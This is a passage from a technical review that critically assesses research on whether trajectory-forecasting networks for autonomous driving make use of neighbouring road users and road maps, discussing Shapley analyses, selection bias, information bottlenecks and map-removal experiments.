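The group examined ETH and UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset of people and vehicles on a university campus, and nuScenes. On all of these datasets, the social interaction score was close to zero, and a random neighbour contributed about as much as a real one. In networks trained on SportVU, which contains tracks of the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games, real neighbours contributed clearly more than a random one.

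Dropping all neighbours at once gave the same picture. The table shows the results for Trajectron++ and for Trajectron++Edge, a variant by Makansi and colleagues with a deeper encoder for the past and a separate link for each neighbour. Errors are comparable only within a dataset:

| Network | Dataset | minADE, with → without neighbours | NLL, with → without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | ETH and UCY | 0.30 → 0.31 | −0.33 → −0.33 |
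| Trajectron++ | Stanford Drone | 1.35 → 1.35 | 1.76 → 1.75 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 → 6.62 | 5.99 → 6.77 |
| Trajectron++Edge | ETH and UCY | 0.30 → 0.30 | −0.39 → −0.41 |
| Trajectron++Edge | Stanford Drone | 1.39 → 1.39 | 1.98 → 1.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.26 → 0.26 | −1.28 → −1.26 |
| Trajectron++Edge | Basketball | 4.78 → 7.49 | 5.97 → 7.19 |

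On nuScenes, Trajectron++ has an error of 0.49 m with or without neighbours in its input. The variant nearly halves this error and also does equally well without neighbours, so its advantage must come from the rest of the input, probably from better use of the target's past. On the basketball data, removing the neighbours raises the error by 36% for Trajectron++ and by 57% for the variant.

In three rows, the average NLL improves slightly when the neighbours are missing. The largest improvement is 0.02, or about 2% more probability density on the true path, and on nuScenes the variant's NLL gets worse by the same amount. The group reports no spread across training seeds, so the simplest explanation is that the networks ignore their neighbours and these small differences are noise, rather than that neighbours mislead the networks.

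For a fourth network, PECNet, the choice of score can hide the effect of removing neighbours. Without them, its minADE on basketball rose from 7.95 to 9.78, but its minFDE stayed at 17.38. PECNet predicts the endpoints of its paths before it models interactions, so neighbours presumably can't affect where a path ends.

### Weak networks or uneventful data?

The results on the ordinary datasets could mean either that the networks fail to use interactions that would help them or that the data contain few interactions that matter. Makansi and colleagues write in their abstract that the networks are "unable to reason about interactions", but their basketball result counts against a general inability, because the same designs learned to use interactions when trained on data with many of them.

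The basketball figures may exaggerate how much forecasters rely on the other players, though. Every training scene had a full court, so some of the extra error for a player alone on the court could come from the input being unfamiliar. The group's test with substitute players, which kept the court full, suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main cause. The ball also complicates the comparison with traffic, because players run after it or position themselves around it, and no single object on a street explains so much of everyone's movement.

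Other work supports the view that the data are uneventful. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021) ranks scenes by the error of a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that here extends past motion in a nearly straight line. In pedestrian data, the scenes it predicts badly are rare and scattered among many easy ones. Driving data seem similar. According to *InterHub* (2024), about 3% of the scenarios in several driving datasets contain an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1% contain an interaction between more. These shares depend on what counts as an interaction. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) classes following another car at a safe distance as routine behaviour, even though a forecast for the following car must still account for when the car in front brakes.

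If interactions are this rare, ignoring them barely changes the average error over all scenes. Suppose every scene starts with an error of 0.49 m, and removing neighbours doubles the error in the 4% of scenes where they matter. The average rises only to 0.51 m. A network could therefore predict badly in the scenes where a collision is most likely and still have an excellent average. Some driving planners have a similar weakness because they rely too much on their own car's speed.

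The rarity of interactions also affects what networks can learn. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) argues that a network can't learn interactions from data in which most people stand still or walk in straight lines. Its benchmark, TrajNet++, therefore consists mainly of scenes in which the target follows someone, avoids someone or walks in a group. It also counts how often a predicted path runs into a neighbour, because a small sidestep that prevents a collision hardly changes the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. The networks may therefore have failed to learn interactions because their training data contained too few, in which case both readings are partly right.

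### What a contribution of zero can show

Makansi and colleagues relate their method to Granger causality, a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if adding its past to all the other available information improves predictions of the second series. In traffic, a neighbour Granger-causes the target's movement if the neighbour's past improves a forecast that already uses the target's past, the other neighbours and the map.

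Inferring a real influence from such a test requires three assumptions. First, every influence takes some time, so the cause appears in the data before its effect. This can fail on nuScenes, where the labels are half a second apart and a driver may react between two of them. Second, there is no hidden common cause, such as a fallen branch that is missing from the input and makes two cars brake. Third, the prediction is optimal, meaning it uses all the statistical information in the past.

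Neural networks don't guarantee the third condition, so a contribution of zero doesn't show that a neighbour has no influence on the target, as Makansi and colleagues acknowledge. The network may not have learned to use that neighbour. A zero indicates a failure of the network only if other evidence shows that the neighbour mattered. If the first two conditions hold, a neighbour with a positive average contribution probably does influence the target.

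Their method also differs from a standard Granger test in two ways. They examined one trained network instead of training separate ones with and without each input, and they averaged over combinations of the other inputs instead of always including them all. They did run one standard comparison, retraining Trajectron++ on ETH and UCY without any neighbours, and its minADE stayed at 0.30 m. Even this result doesn't show whether a better-designed network would have gained anything from the neighbours' movements.

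Newer networks seem to use neighbouring road users on nuScenes. Jost and colleagues found in 2026 that removing all neighbours raised the error of one such network, QEANet, from 1.20 to 1.32 m, averaged over five training seeds. Part of this rise may occur because empty streets are unfamiliar to the network, but QEANet clearly reacts to its neighbours, whereas Trajectron++ hardly did on the same recordings.

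## Why do some neighbours make predictions worse?

QEANet predicts better with neighbours than without them, but this comparison measures only their combined effect. Deleting neighbours in groups, as Roelofs and colleagues did, can't show whether each one helps a little or whether some help a lot while others do harm. In April 2026, Jost and colleagues measured the contributions of individual neighbours and concluded that many make predictions worse, which they call a "surprising and critical flaw" in current forecasters.

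### Helpful and harmful neighbours

The group examined five forecasting models. QEANet and LAformer use the nuScenes dataset, while MTR, EDA and BeTop use Waymo's. BeTop jointly predicts the paths of two interacting road users. The group trained BeTop with three random seeds and the others with five. To save computation, it used only 20% of the Waymo dataset for MTR and EDA.

Like Makansi and colleagues, Jost and colleagues used Shapley values, here to measure how much each neighbour changed the NLL. They call a neighbour that lowers the NLL in a scene a "Super Agent" and one that raises it a "Confounding Agent". "Helpful" and "harmful" are clearer names, because a confounder in statistics is a common cause, such as the fallen branch that makes two cars brake, whereas a "Confounding Agent" is only a neighbour that made one prediction worse.

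The group then ran an insertion test on QEANet, starting with no neighbours in the scene and adding them one at a time, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error falls as helpful neighbours are added and rises again as harmful ones are added, giving a U-shaped curve.

We can learn little from the U shape alone, because any sorted mixture of helpful and harmful contributions produces one. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) showed that when a model simply adds up the effects of its inputs, adding the inputs in random order gives a straight line on average, while sorting them by Shapley value bends the curve as far from that line as possible. Suppose a prediction has an error of 1.0 m without neighbours, and four neighbours change it by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2 m. Adding them in that order takes the error from 1.0 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and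 0.9 m. The informative features are the depth of the U and how far its right end lies below its left end.

The table gives minADE in metres at three points on this curve. The last column shows how much of the improvement from the helpful neighbours disappears when the harmful ones join them:

| Network | Dataset | No neighbours | Only helpful ones | All neighbours | Share of the improvement lost |
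|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| BeTop | Waymo, pairs | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |

Jost and colleagues write that the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out. This is roughly true of the two nuScenes networks but not of the others. MTR's error falls by less than 1% when it receives only the helpful neighbours, and rises by 28% when it receives no neighbours at all. The figures for EDA are similar. Some of the rise may occur because empty streets are unlike the training data, but the small fall suggests that harmful neighbours add very little error.

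The MTR and EDA figures cover only scenes with up to 24 road users, because Shapley values take too long to compute in larger ones. Nearly half of Waymo's scenes contain more than 32, so harmful neighbours might matter more in the crowded scenes that the analysis left out.

Even on nuScenes, the size of the cancellation depends on the score. The table uses the best of ten paths for QEANet and LAformer. With the best of five, the share lost falls to 46% for QEANet and 12% for LAformer, but with NLL it rises to 67% and 75%. The harm looks largest on NLL, the score the group used to decide which neighbours were harmful, which is a reason to examine how the group chose them.

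### Choosing neighbours with the answer in hand

These Shapley values depend on the true path, so Jost and colleagues used the path the driver actually took to pick the helpful neighbours in each scene, then scored the predictions against that same path. They acknowledge this and call the helpful-only result a theoretical performance. But choosing neighbours this way lowers the error even if their effects on the prediction are pure noise.

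For example, suppose a car always ends up either 1 m ahead of or 1 m behind the point a network would predict from the car's own past, with equal probability. Two parked cars, A and B, have no bearing on which happens, but A shifts the network's prediction forward by 0.2 m and B shifts it back by 0.2 m.

| Neighbours in the input | Error if the car ends up ahead | Error if it ends up behind | Average error |
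|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| A only | 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 1.0 m |
| B only | 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m |
| A and B | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Whichever helped | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |

Neighbour A is helpful when the car ends up ahead, and neighbour B is helpful when it ends up behind. Keeping only the helpful neighbour cuts the error by 20%, so the insertion curve is U-shaped, with the error falling from 1.0 m to 0.8 m and then rising back to 1.0 m. No forecaster could reach 0.8 m in traffic, because its input doesn't show which parked car to ignore.

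*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this kind of procedure circular analysis. In its example, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so they split the neurons by how active they were before treatment. The quiet neurons then seem to become more active and the active ones less so, but noise alone could produce this pattern.

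A perfect forecaster would have harmful neighbours too. Suppose that 70% of drivers brake when a pedestrian walks up to a certain crossing, and that 20% brake there overall. A perfect forecaster gives braking a probability of 70% if it receives the pedestrian and 20% if it doesn't. In the 30% of cases where the driver keeps going, the pedestrian made the forecast worse, so the analysis would label the pedestrian as harmful. These are the average NLLs over all the scenes with a pedestrian:

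- 1.19 without the pedestrian;
- 0.61 with the pedestrian;
- 0.32 with the pedestrian only where that helped.

The forecaster can't be improved, but the selection makes it look as though ignoring some pedestrians would halve its NLL.

No input makes a perfect forecaster's predictions worse on average. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) derive this in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* for Shapley values of the error averaged over a dataset, when the score is squared error or cross-entropy (the equivalent of NLL for a choice between categories). Their result assumes averaging over a missing input's likely values, given the other inputs, rather than leaving it blank. A kind of neighbour that raised the NLL on average would therefore point to a flaw in the network. If a neighbour raised it in just one scene, the driver may only have done something unlikely.

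Leaving out the harmful neighbours improved minADE for MTR and EDA by less than 1%, even though the true path was used to identify them. Because that selection favours finding harm, the small improvement is stronger evidence that these neighbours do little damage. The helpful neighbours that remain aren't necessarily the best possible set, because Shapley values credit each neighbour separately, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples in which they are a poor guide to choosing a subset of inputs. But if harmful neighbours seriously damaged these networks' best paths, removing them all should have made a visible difference.

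### Do the networks agree on who helps?

If some neighbours are misleading in themselves, the same ones should tend to worsen the predictions of different networks. Jost and colleagues tested this by counting how often five evaluations rated the same neighbour as helpful. They did this once with a single trained QEANet and five inference seeds, which vary the random choices made after training, and once with five QEANets trained from different seeds.

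For the single network, most neighbours either helped predictions under nearly every inference seed or harmed them under nearly every seed. The five separately trained networks agreed on which neighbours helped and which harmed little more often than chance would predict. If each neighbour were equally likely to help or harm each network at random, all five would agree on about 6% of neighbours, and the observed counts closely follow this random baseline.

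The example with the parked cars would produce the same pattern. One network always shifts its prediction forward in response to A, so its ratings are stable across repeated evaluations. A second network may have learned to shift its prediction back, and would then rate A as harmful in the same scenes where the first rates it as helpful. The agreement test therefore supports the view that networks react to many neighbours in arbitrary ways. It counts against the view that particular neighbours are misleading, because the networks should then have agreed on which ones.

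However, the test counts only whether each neighbour helped, so a van 60 metres away that barely changes the NLL has the same weight as the car braking in front. If networks agreed on the few neighbours that matter but disagreed on dozens that hardly do, the overall counts would still look random.

Research on other models suggests that networks trained repeatedly on the same data do not reliably arrive at the same way of making decisions, although Jost and colleagues expected them to. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that image classifiers with different random initial weights often relied on markedly different parts of a picture, even when they gave the same answer for it. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports nearly the same contrast as the QEANet test, using data from online courses.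 A new training seed changed the importance of the inputs considerably, while a new seed for the explanation method changed it much less.

The size of the dataset may also matter. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the training seed and the Shapley sampling seed separately for models of credit risk, income and diabetes. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on datasets of a few hundred people, while sampling caused more on datasets of about 45,000. The QEANets may therefore disagree partly because nuScenes is small.

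### A fairer test

Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using one part of the data to form groups and another part to test them. Similarly, one could choose the helpful neighbours with a network trained from one seed, then give only those neighbours to a network trained from another seed. Jost and colleagues already have five trained networks for most designs, so this would need no new training. As a comparison, one would delete the same number of neighbours at random, because a scene with fewer neighbours may itself be unfamiliar to the network.

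In the parked-car example, if A shifts the second network's prediction forward in half of the scenes and back in the other half, keeping A where it helped the first network gives errors of 0.8 and 1.2 m. These average 1.0 m, so the improvement would disappear. The near-random agreement between the QEANets suggests that much of their improvement would disappear too, unless a few strong neighbours account for most of it.

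If the improvement persisted after the change of network, it would show that the networks respond similarly to those neighbours, but not that the response is wrong. Any good forecaster would predict braking when a pedestrian approaches the crossing, and would score badly when the driver keeps going. To rule out this explanation, one must choose which neighbours to delete without using the future of the scene being scored. One could use half of the scenes to find which kinds of neighbour raise the average NLL, such as parked cars beyond a certain distance, and then delete those kinds from the other half. If the average NLL improved there, the networks would be responding wrongly to those kinds of neighbour.

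### Training scenes and new scenes

Jost and colleagues also ran the insertion test on scenes from QEANet's training data. The harmful neighbours had a much weaker effect there than in the validation scenes, where they almost cancelled out the helpful ones. The researchers take this as a hint of overfitting.

The selection problem affects this comparison less than it affects the depth of the U, because the two ends of the curve, the errors with no neighbours and with all of them, don't depend on how the neighbours are sorted. If the harm from some neighbours nearly cancels the help from others only in new scenes, then neighbours as a whole must help QEANet more in the scenes it trained on. QEANet may have partly memorised those scenes, using an arrangement of cars to identify a street corner and reproduce what the target did there.

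So some of what QEANet learned about neighbours probably doesn't carry over to new scenes. That is ordinary overfitting, because a shortcut would have kept working on the validation scenes. The problem may not be unique to neighbours. Networks usually fit their training examples better than new ones, and the road or the target's own past might show a similar gap.

On nuScenes, the harm from some neighbours nearly cancels the help from others, but this doesn't happen for MTR and EDA. Overfitting could help explain the difference, because even the fifth of Waymo's data used to train MTR and EDA is many times larger than nuScenes. It doesn't explain why BeTop, which was trained on the complete Waymo dataset, still lost a quarter of the improvement from its helpful neighbours to harmful ones.

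### Neighbours that people consider relevant

Jost and colleagues compared the Shapley values for MTR with human labels of which neighbours influenced the driver. Causal neighbours were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and the ratings of non-causal ones matched the random baseline. They conclude that the network doesn't prioritise causally relevant road users.

Their own deletion results point the other way. These are the average changes in minADE, up or down, as a share of the original error:

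| Network | Causal neighbours deleted | Non-causal neighbours deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |

For MTR and EDA, deleting the causal neighbours changed the error four to five times as much as deleting the others, although causal neighbours make up only about 13% of neighbours in Waymo's validation scenes. Roelofs and colleagues found corresponding changes of 41% and 37.5% for MultiPath++, so MTR and EDA seem considerably more selective. Distance may still explain part of the difference, since causal neighbours are usually closer to the target.

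The two results are compatible, because the deletion test measures how strongly a network reacts to a neighbour, while the Shapley ratings measure whether that reaction brought the prediction closer to what the driver did. The pedestrian at the crossing is highly relevant, but would be rated harmful in 30% of scenes even for a perfect forecaster. A weak tendency for causal neighbours to be helpful therefore doesn't show that MTR fails to prioritise them.

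The most suspicious neighbours in the study are the non-causal ones that worsened the predictions of all five MTR networks. On average, each raised the NLL by more than 4, which means that the forecast put less than a fiftieth as much probability density on the true path as it did without that neighbour. Chance alone would make some neighbours harmful in all five networks, but it wouldn't explain why their effect is so large. A car with no influence on the driver could have distorted every network's forecast in the same way. The driver may also have done something so unusual that any reaction to the neighbours scored badly. The next step would be to look at the scenes.

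### Limiting what neighbours can contribute

To reduce the influence of unhelpful neighbours, Jost and colleagues added a conditional information bottleneck to each network. They took the idea from *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning* (2023), which applies it to pairs of molecules. The module sits between the encoder and the interaction stage. It compresses the numbers that describe the neighbours, taking the target's state into account, before the network combines them with the target and the lanes.

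Training aims to minimise

$$\beta\, I(N;Z\mid P)\;-\;I(F;Z\mid P)$$

where $N$ is the information about the neighbours, $P$ the target's own past, $F$ the target's future and $Z$ the compressed version of $N$. The symbol $I(A;B\mid C)$ stands for conditional mutual information, the amount that $A$ reveals about $B$ when one already knows $C$. The first term charges the network a price, $\beta$, for every bit it keeps about the neighbours. The other term rewards it for keeping whatever improves the forecast beyond what the target's past already shows. The group tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

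Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Recording that the car in front is braking takes 1 bit and provides 0.5 bits about the target's future. Keeping it changes the objective by 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the network should keep it. The exact position of a distant parked van takes 3 bits and provides 0.01 bits. Keeping that would change the objective by 0.1 × 3 − 0.01 = +0.29, so the network should drop it. Real networks can't compute these quantities exactly. The molecule paper describes an earlier method that limits information flow by adding random noise to the representation.

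The effect on accuracy was mixed (minADE in metres, with all neighbours present):

| Network | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 |

MTR and EDA have lower errors here than in the Shapley analysis because these figures cover the full validation set. The improvements are 1 to 2%, and QEANet's is no larger than the typical spread between training seeds. QEANet also improved by about as much when it received no neighbours, so the bottleneck had not made it better at using them, as the group acknowledges.

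Jost and colleagues argue that MTR and EDA became more selective, because the gap between the errors with and without neighbours increased. In their Shapley analysis, however, MTR's gap shrank from 0.193 to 0.172 m and EDA's barely changed, going from 0.168 to 0.171 m. The advantage of using only the helpful neighbours almost disappeared in both networks, but it was small to begin with.

The bottleneck made the networks less sensitive to disturbances. When the group added random noise to the input tracks, LAformer's error changed by about a third as much as before, though QEANet's sensitivity fell only slightly. Deleting non-causal neighbours changed MTR's error by 11.6% instead of 12.7%, and EDA's by 14.8% instead of 17.0%. But deleting causal neighbours also had less effect, changing MTR's error by 58.1% instead of 61.7% and EDA's by 65.6% instead of 72.7%. Most of the effect therefore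 looks like a weaker response to neighbours in general, which isn't clearly desirable when the neighbour is a braking car.

LAformer with the bottleneck also provides the study's best evidence that neighbours harm predictions on average. Its NLL was 35.7 with all neighbours and 34.0 with none, and this comparison involves no selection. Covert and colleagues' result implies that an optimal forecaster should not do better without an input. Yet removing the neighbours worsened the same network's minADE from 0.985 to 1.032 m. Jost and colleagues note that LAformer is weak at estimating the probability of each of its paths, so the neighbours may have improved the paths while making the network too confident in the wrong ones.

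The group reports that, with the bottleneck, networks from different training seeds still disagreed about who was helpful, the influence of non-causal neighbours still followed the random baseline, and "the reliance on causal agents does not increase". The causal neighbours that all five MTR networks rated as helpful did lower the NLL by about 3 on average, compared with 0.5 before. But these neighbours were chosen by outcome, so their stronger effect doesn't show that the networks can recognise which neighbours are causal.

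The objective does not train the network to make that distinction. It rewards any information that predicts the target's future in the training data, whether or not the neighbour influenced the driver. If rows of parked cars show where the road runs in nearly every training scene, keeping that information takes little capacity and improves prediction, so the bottleneck will let it through.

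## Do forecasters use the road layout?

A forecaster that receives an accurate map might not use it, and its average error can be low either way. If it does use the map, it shouldn't need parked cars to find the road.

### How a map enters a forecaster

Many networks, like MotionCNN, receive the map as a picture. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take a top-down image with a separate layer for each kind of feature, such as drivable area or crosswalks, and a convolutional network encodes the part around the target (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*).

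Other networks receive the map's chains of points, called polylines, directly. PGP, for example, cuts each lane's centreline into short segments and records each segment's position and direction, and whether it lies on a stop line or crosswalk. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* that pictures lose fine geometric detail, and that polylines let a network focus on the lanes that matter to the target.

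In both forms, much of what the map contains is also in the tracks. Suppose a car rounds a bend at 10 metres per second and its heading changes by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. Dividing the speed by the turning rate gives the radius of the bend, 50 metres, so a network could follow the road for some time by continuing the same curve. If the car is still on the straight before the bend, its own track doesn't show the curve, but a car 30 metres ahead may already be turning. The network needs the map only when the road is about to change and no other vehicle is on it.

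### Forecasts from motion alone

Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2021), in *Raising context awareness in motion forecasting*, tested how much two networks gain from context on nuScenes. They compared Trajectron++ and HalentNet, a version of Trajectron++ with a different training method, with variants that received neither the map nor the neighbours. They also proposed a training method called CAB, which is meant to make Trajectron++ use its context. These are the results for each network's single most likely path over six seconds:

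| Forecaster | Average error | Final error | Paths that leave the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.61 m | 11.21 m | 14% |
| Best of four simple extrapolations | 3.70 m | 9.09 m | 12% |
| Trajectron++, no context | 3.80 m | 10.94 m | 27% |
| Trajectron++ | 3.65 m | 10.45 m | 23% |
| HalentNet, no context | 3.17 m | 8.64 m | 27% |
| HalentNet | 3.29 m | 8.83 m | 28% |
| Trajectron++ with CAB | 2.90 m | 8.02 m | 13% |

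Context lowers the average error of Trajectron++ by only 4%, and HalentNet does slightly better without it. Ben-Younes and colleagues conclude that the networks make little use of context and rely on the target's current motion. They attribute this to the data, in which a car that has been driving straight at a steady speed nearly always continues to do so.

In their results, Trajectron++ does seem to use its context in scenes where past motion is a poor guide, but the average over all scenes hides this. They ranked the scenes by the error of a Kalman filter, which roughly continues the past motion. In the hardest 1%, context lowered the final error of Trajectron++ from 15.80 to 13.12 m, or 17%. HalentNet also benefits from context when the score covers its whole predicted distribution, with the average error falling from 4.13 to 3.98 m.

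The group also calculated Shapley values for the distance to Trajectron++'s predicted endpoint in some example scenes. The target's own motion contributed far more to this distance than the map or the neighbours did. But a car's present speed largely determines how far it will travel in six seconds, so its motion should dominate this measure even in a network that uses the map well to predict direction.

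### How CAB discourages forecasts from motion alone

Trajectron++ first assigns probabilities to a small set of hidden categories, which can stand for decisions such as turning left, and then predicts a path for each category. During training, CAB runs the network twice on each scene, once with the context and once with a blank in its place. It then rewards the network for giving different probabilities in the two runs:

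$$L = L_{\text{context}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{blind}} - \lambda_{KL}\sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

Here $L_{\text{context}}$ and $L_{\text{blind}}$ are the ordinary training losses with and without context, $p(z)$ is the probability of category $z$ with context, and $q(z)$ is its probability without it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The group set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\lambda_{KL}$ to 5.

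Suppose a car approaches a T-junction where it can only turn left or right. From the car's past motion alone, the network gives an 80% probability to going straight and 10% to each turn. If it ignores the map, its forecast with context is the same, so the divergence between the two forecasts is zero. If it uses the map and gives 2% to going straight and 49% to each turn, the divergence is about 1.5, which lowers the loss. The network could also raise the divergence by making its motion-only forecast worse, so the group let the divergence term adjust only the forecast with context.

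On an empty straight road, the right forecast with context may be the same as the blind one, but the reward still pushes the model to make them differ. Only the ordinary loss, which penalises inaccurate forecasts, counteracts this pressure.

CAB lowered the average error of Trajectron++ by 21% and the final error by 23%. Ben-Younes and colleagues attribute the gains to better use of context, but judging by their own figures, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Without any context, HalentNet's average error is 17% below that of Trajectron++, so a different training method can achieve a similar improvement from motion alone. CAB also lowers the final error by less in the hardest 1% of scenes (0.99 m) than over all scenes (2.43 m). If the gain came mainly from the map and the neighbours, it would probably be largest in those hardest scenes, where past motion is a poor guide. However,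 there are fewer than a hundred of them, and some may be unpredictable from any input.

The fall in off-road paths from 23% to 13% does not by itself show map use, because a constant-velocity forecast, which uses no map, leaves the drivable area only 14% of the time. The missing experiment is to blank the context of the network trained with CAB and measure how much worse it gets on the hard scenes.

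### Empty maps and maps drawn on the move

Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, did blank the map, both with and without retraining. They tested AgentFormer, which works from recorded tracks, and two systems that start from camera images, ViP3D and UniAD. For AgentFormer they also tried an online map, meaning one that software draws from the car's cameras as it drives. UniAD always draws its own. The errors are minADE in metres on nuScenes:

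| Network | Usual map | Empty map | Empty map, retrained | Online map | Online map, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 1.851 | 2.747 | 1.966 | 2.712 | 2.057 |
| ViP3D | 3.540 | 3.540 | 3.277 | | |
| UniAD | 1.842 | 1.908 | 1.844 | | |

ViP3D does not use its map, since emptying it changes nothing. UniAD uses its map a little but does just as well after retraining without one. AgentFormer depends heavily on its map, but retraining it without a map removes 87% of the damage from emptying it, the same share as for MotionCNN in the missing-road benchmark. In both cases, most of the damage came from giving the model a blank input it had not seen in training.

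The remaining 0.115 m understates how much the map helps AgentFormer. Retraining AgentFormer with an empty map raises its miss rate, here with a limit of 4 m, from 31.5% to 39.8%. A map may barely change the average error over six seconds and still determine which exit the model predicts a car will take.

Without retraining, AgentFormer did almost as badly with the online map as with no map. Even after retraining, it did about as well with an empty map as with the online one, so the online maps were poor. But a network that had learned how roads constrain cars should have benefited from even a rough map, so AgentFormer may also depend on the exact way the original maps are drawn.

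Xu and colleagues also removed one layer of AgentFormer's map at a time. Removing the layer for lanes and drivable area raised the error by 0.171 m, while removing the road dividers or the lane dividers raised it by less than 0.01 m each. These increases add up to less than 0.19 m, compared with 0.896 m when all the layers were removed together, so each layer seems to make up for the loss of another.

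### Small changes to the map

Emptying a map is a crude change. Zheng and colleagues instead searched for the small changes that would do the most damage, as an attacker with access to the map server might. In picture maps they changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range, and in polyline maps they moved the points by a small amount. With ten predicted paths per target, the average error on nuScenes rose as follows:

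| Network | Form of the map | Original map | Altered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Picture | 2.37 m | 4.43 m |
| AgentFormer | Picture | 1.45 m | 2.59 m |
| PGP | Polylines | 0.94 m | 1.61 m |
| LaPred | Polylines | 1.22 m | 1.73 m |

The search used the network's internal calculations and the target's true future path, so these results are worst cases. Attacks that used only the network's output raised the errors by 14% to 34%.

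The result for Trajectron++ is surprising, because removing the map and the neighbours hardly affects its average error. The map evidently affects its forecasts, but a network can be very sensitive to its map input without having learned how roads constrain cars. On a small subset, the attack raised the error from 1.31 to 2.05 m, and a filter that removes details smaller than three pixels across brought it back down to 1.32 m. The attack had therefore worked through fine pixel patterns that leave the layout of the road unchanged.

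Moving a lane's points is different because it changes the layout. In one example, PGP predicted a lane change after the attack. If the altered lane led sideways, following it would be a reasonable response to a false map.

### Telling the forecaster how sure the map is

Online maps are least reliable where parked vehicles hide the road or where it is far from the cameras. Gu and colleagues extended several mapping networks to estimate how far off each point on a polyline is likely to be. They then gave these estimates, along with the map, to two forecasters, HiVT and DenseTNT.

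The reported improvement of up to 15% is in HiVT's miss rate, which fell from 9.8% to 8.3% with one of the mapping networks. HiVT's minADE improved by 2 to 4%. DenseTNT's minADE improved by up to 5% with some mapping networks but got 4% worse with another.

In the same study, DenseTNT also made better forecasts on average with a worse map. Its minADE was 0.881 m with the true map and 0.847 m with lane centrelines estimated from camera images. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the mapping network sometimes producing several centrelines for one lane. DenseTNT selects likely endpoints using the centrelines, so the duplicates add candidate endpoints within the lane. If they are right, DenseTNT improved because the faulty map happened to suit its endpoint search, not because the true map had misled it.

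*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* examined when the uncertainty estimates help. For each scene it compared how far the car turned in the past two seconds with how far it turned in the next two:

$$\Delta\theta = |\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{future}}|$$

A car that turns 20 degrees in both periods has a $\Delta\theta$ of zero, just like a car driving straight. In the 52% of scenes where $\Delta\theta$ was below 1 (presumably a degree), the uncertainty estimates raised HiVT's minADE from 0.3466 to 0.3490 m. They lowered it in scenes with larger changes. The increase is only about two millimetres, so it is safer to conclude that the estimates make no difference in steady driving. That would make sense, because the car's past already shows where it is going.

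To exploit the pattern, the study runs the forecaster twice, with and without the estimates, and blends the two results:

$$\hat{y} = w_{\text{base}}\,\hat{y}_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{unc}}\,\hat{y}_{\text{unc}}, \qquad w_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{unc}} = 1$$

A small network, the gate, uses the two predicted paths to set the weight of each forecast. In training, it learns to give more weight to the better forecast in each scene. The gate learned to distinguish steady driving from other scenes, as intended. It gave the forecast without uncertainty estimates an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 elsewhere.

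Adding the gate to HiVT lowered minADE by 0.7% to 2.5% compared with always using the estimates. Some of this improvement could come from blending alone, since the average of two forecasts often beats either one. Comparing the gate with a fixed half-and-half blend would help test this. With a revised uncertainty estimate added, the improvement reached 6%. DenseTNT's miss rate fell to 15.9%, from 17.2% without any estimates, an improvement of about 7%. The study's headline figure of 23.6% is larger because it compares against the 20.8% miss rate with the earlier estimates, which had made DenseTNT worse.

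### Forecasters without a map

Recent map-free forecasters come close to map-based ones, and some beat them. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BEVTraj*, built a network that takes camera and laser data instead of a map. They compared it with networks that receive a map and with two that receive only the tracks of road users (minADE in metres):

| Network | Source of road information | nuScenes, best of 5 | nuScenes, best of 10 | Argoverse 2, best of 5 | Argoverse 2, best of 10 |
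|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred | Tracks only | 2.29 | 1.77 | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| GATraj | Tracks only | 1.86 | 1.43 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| AutoBots | Map | 1.68 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| MTR | Map | 1.21 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
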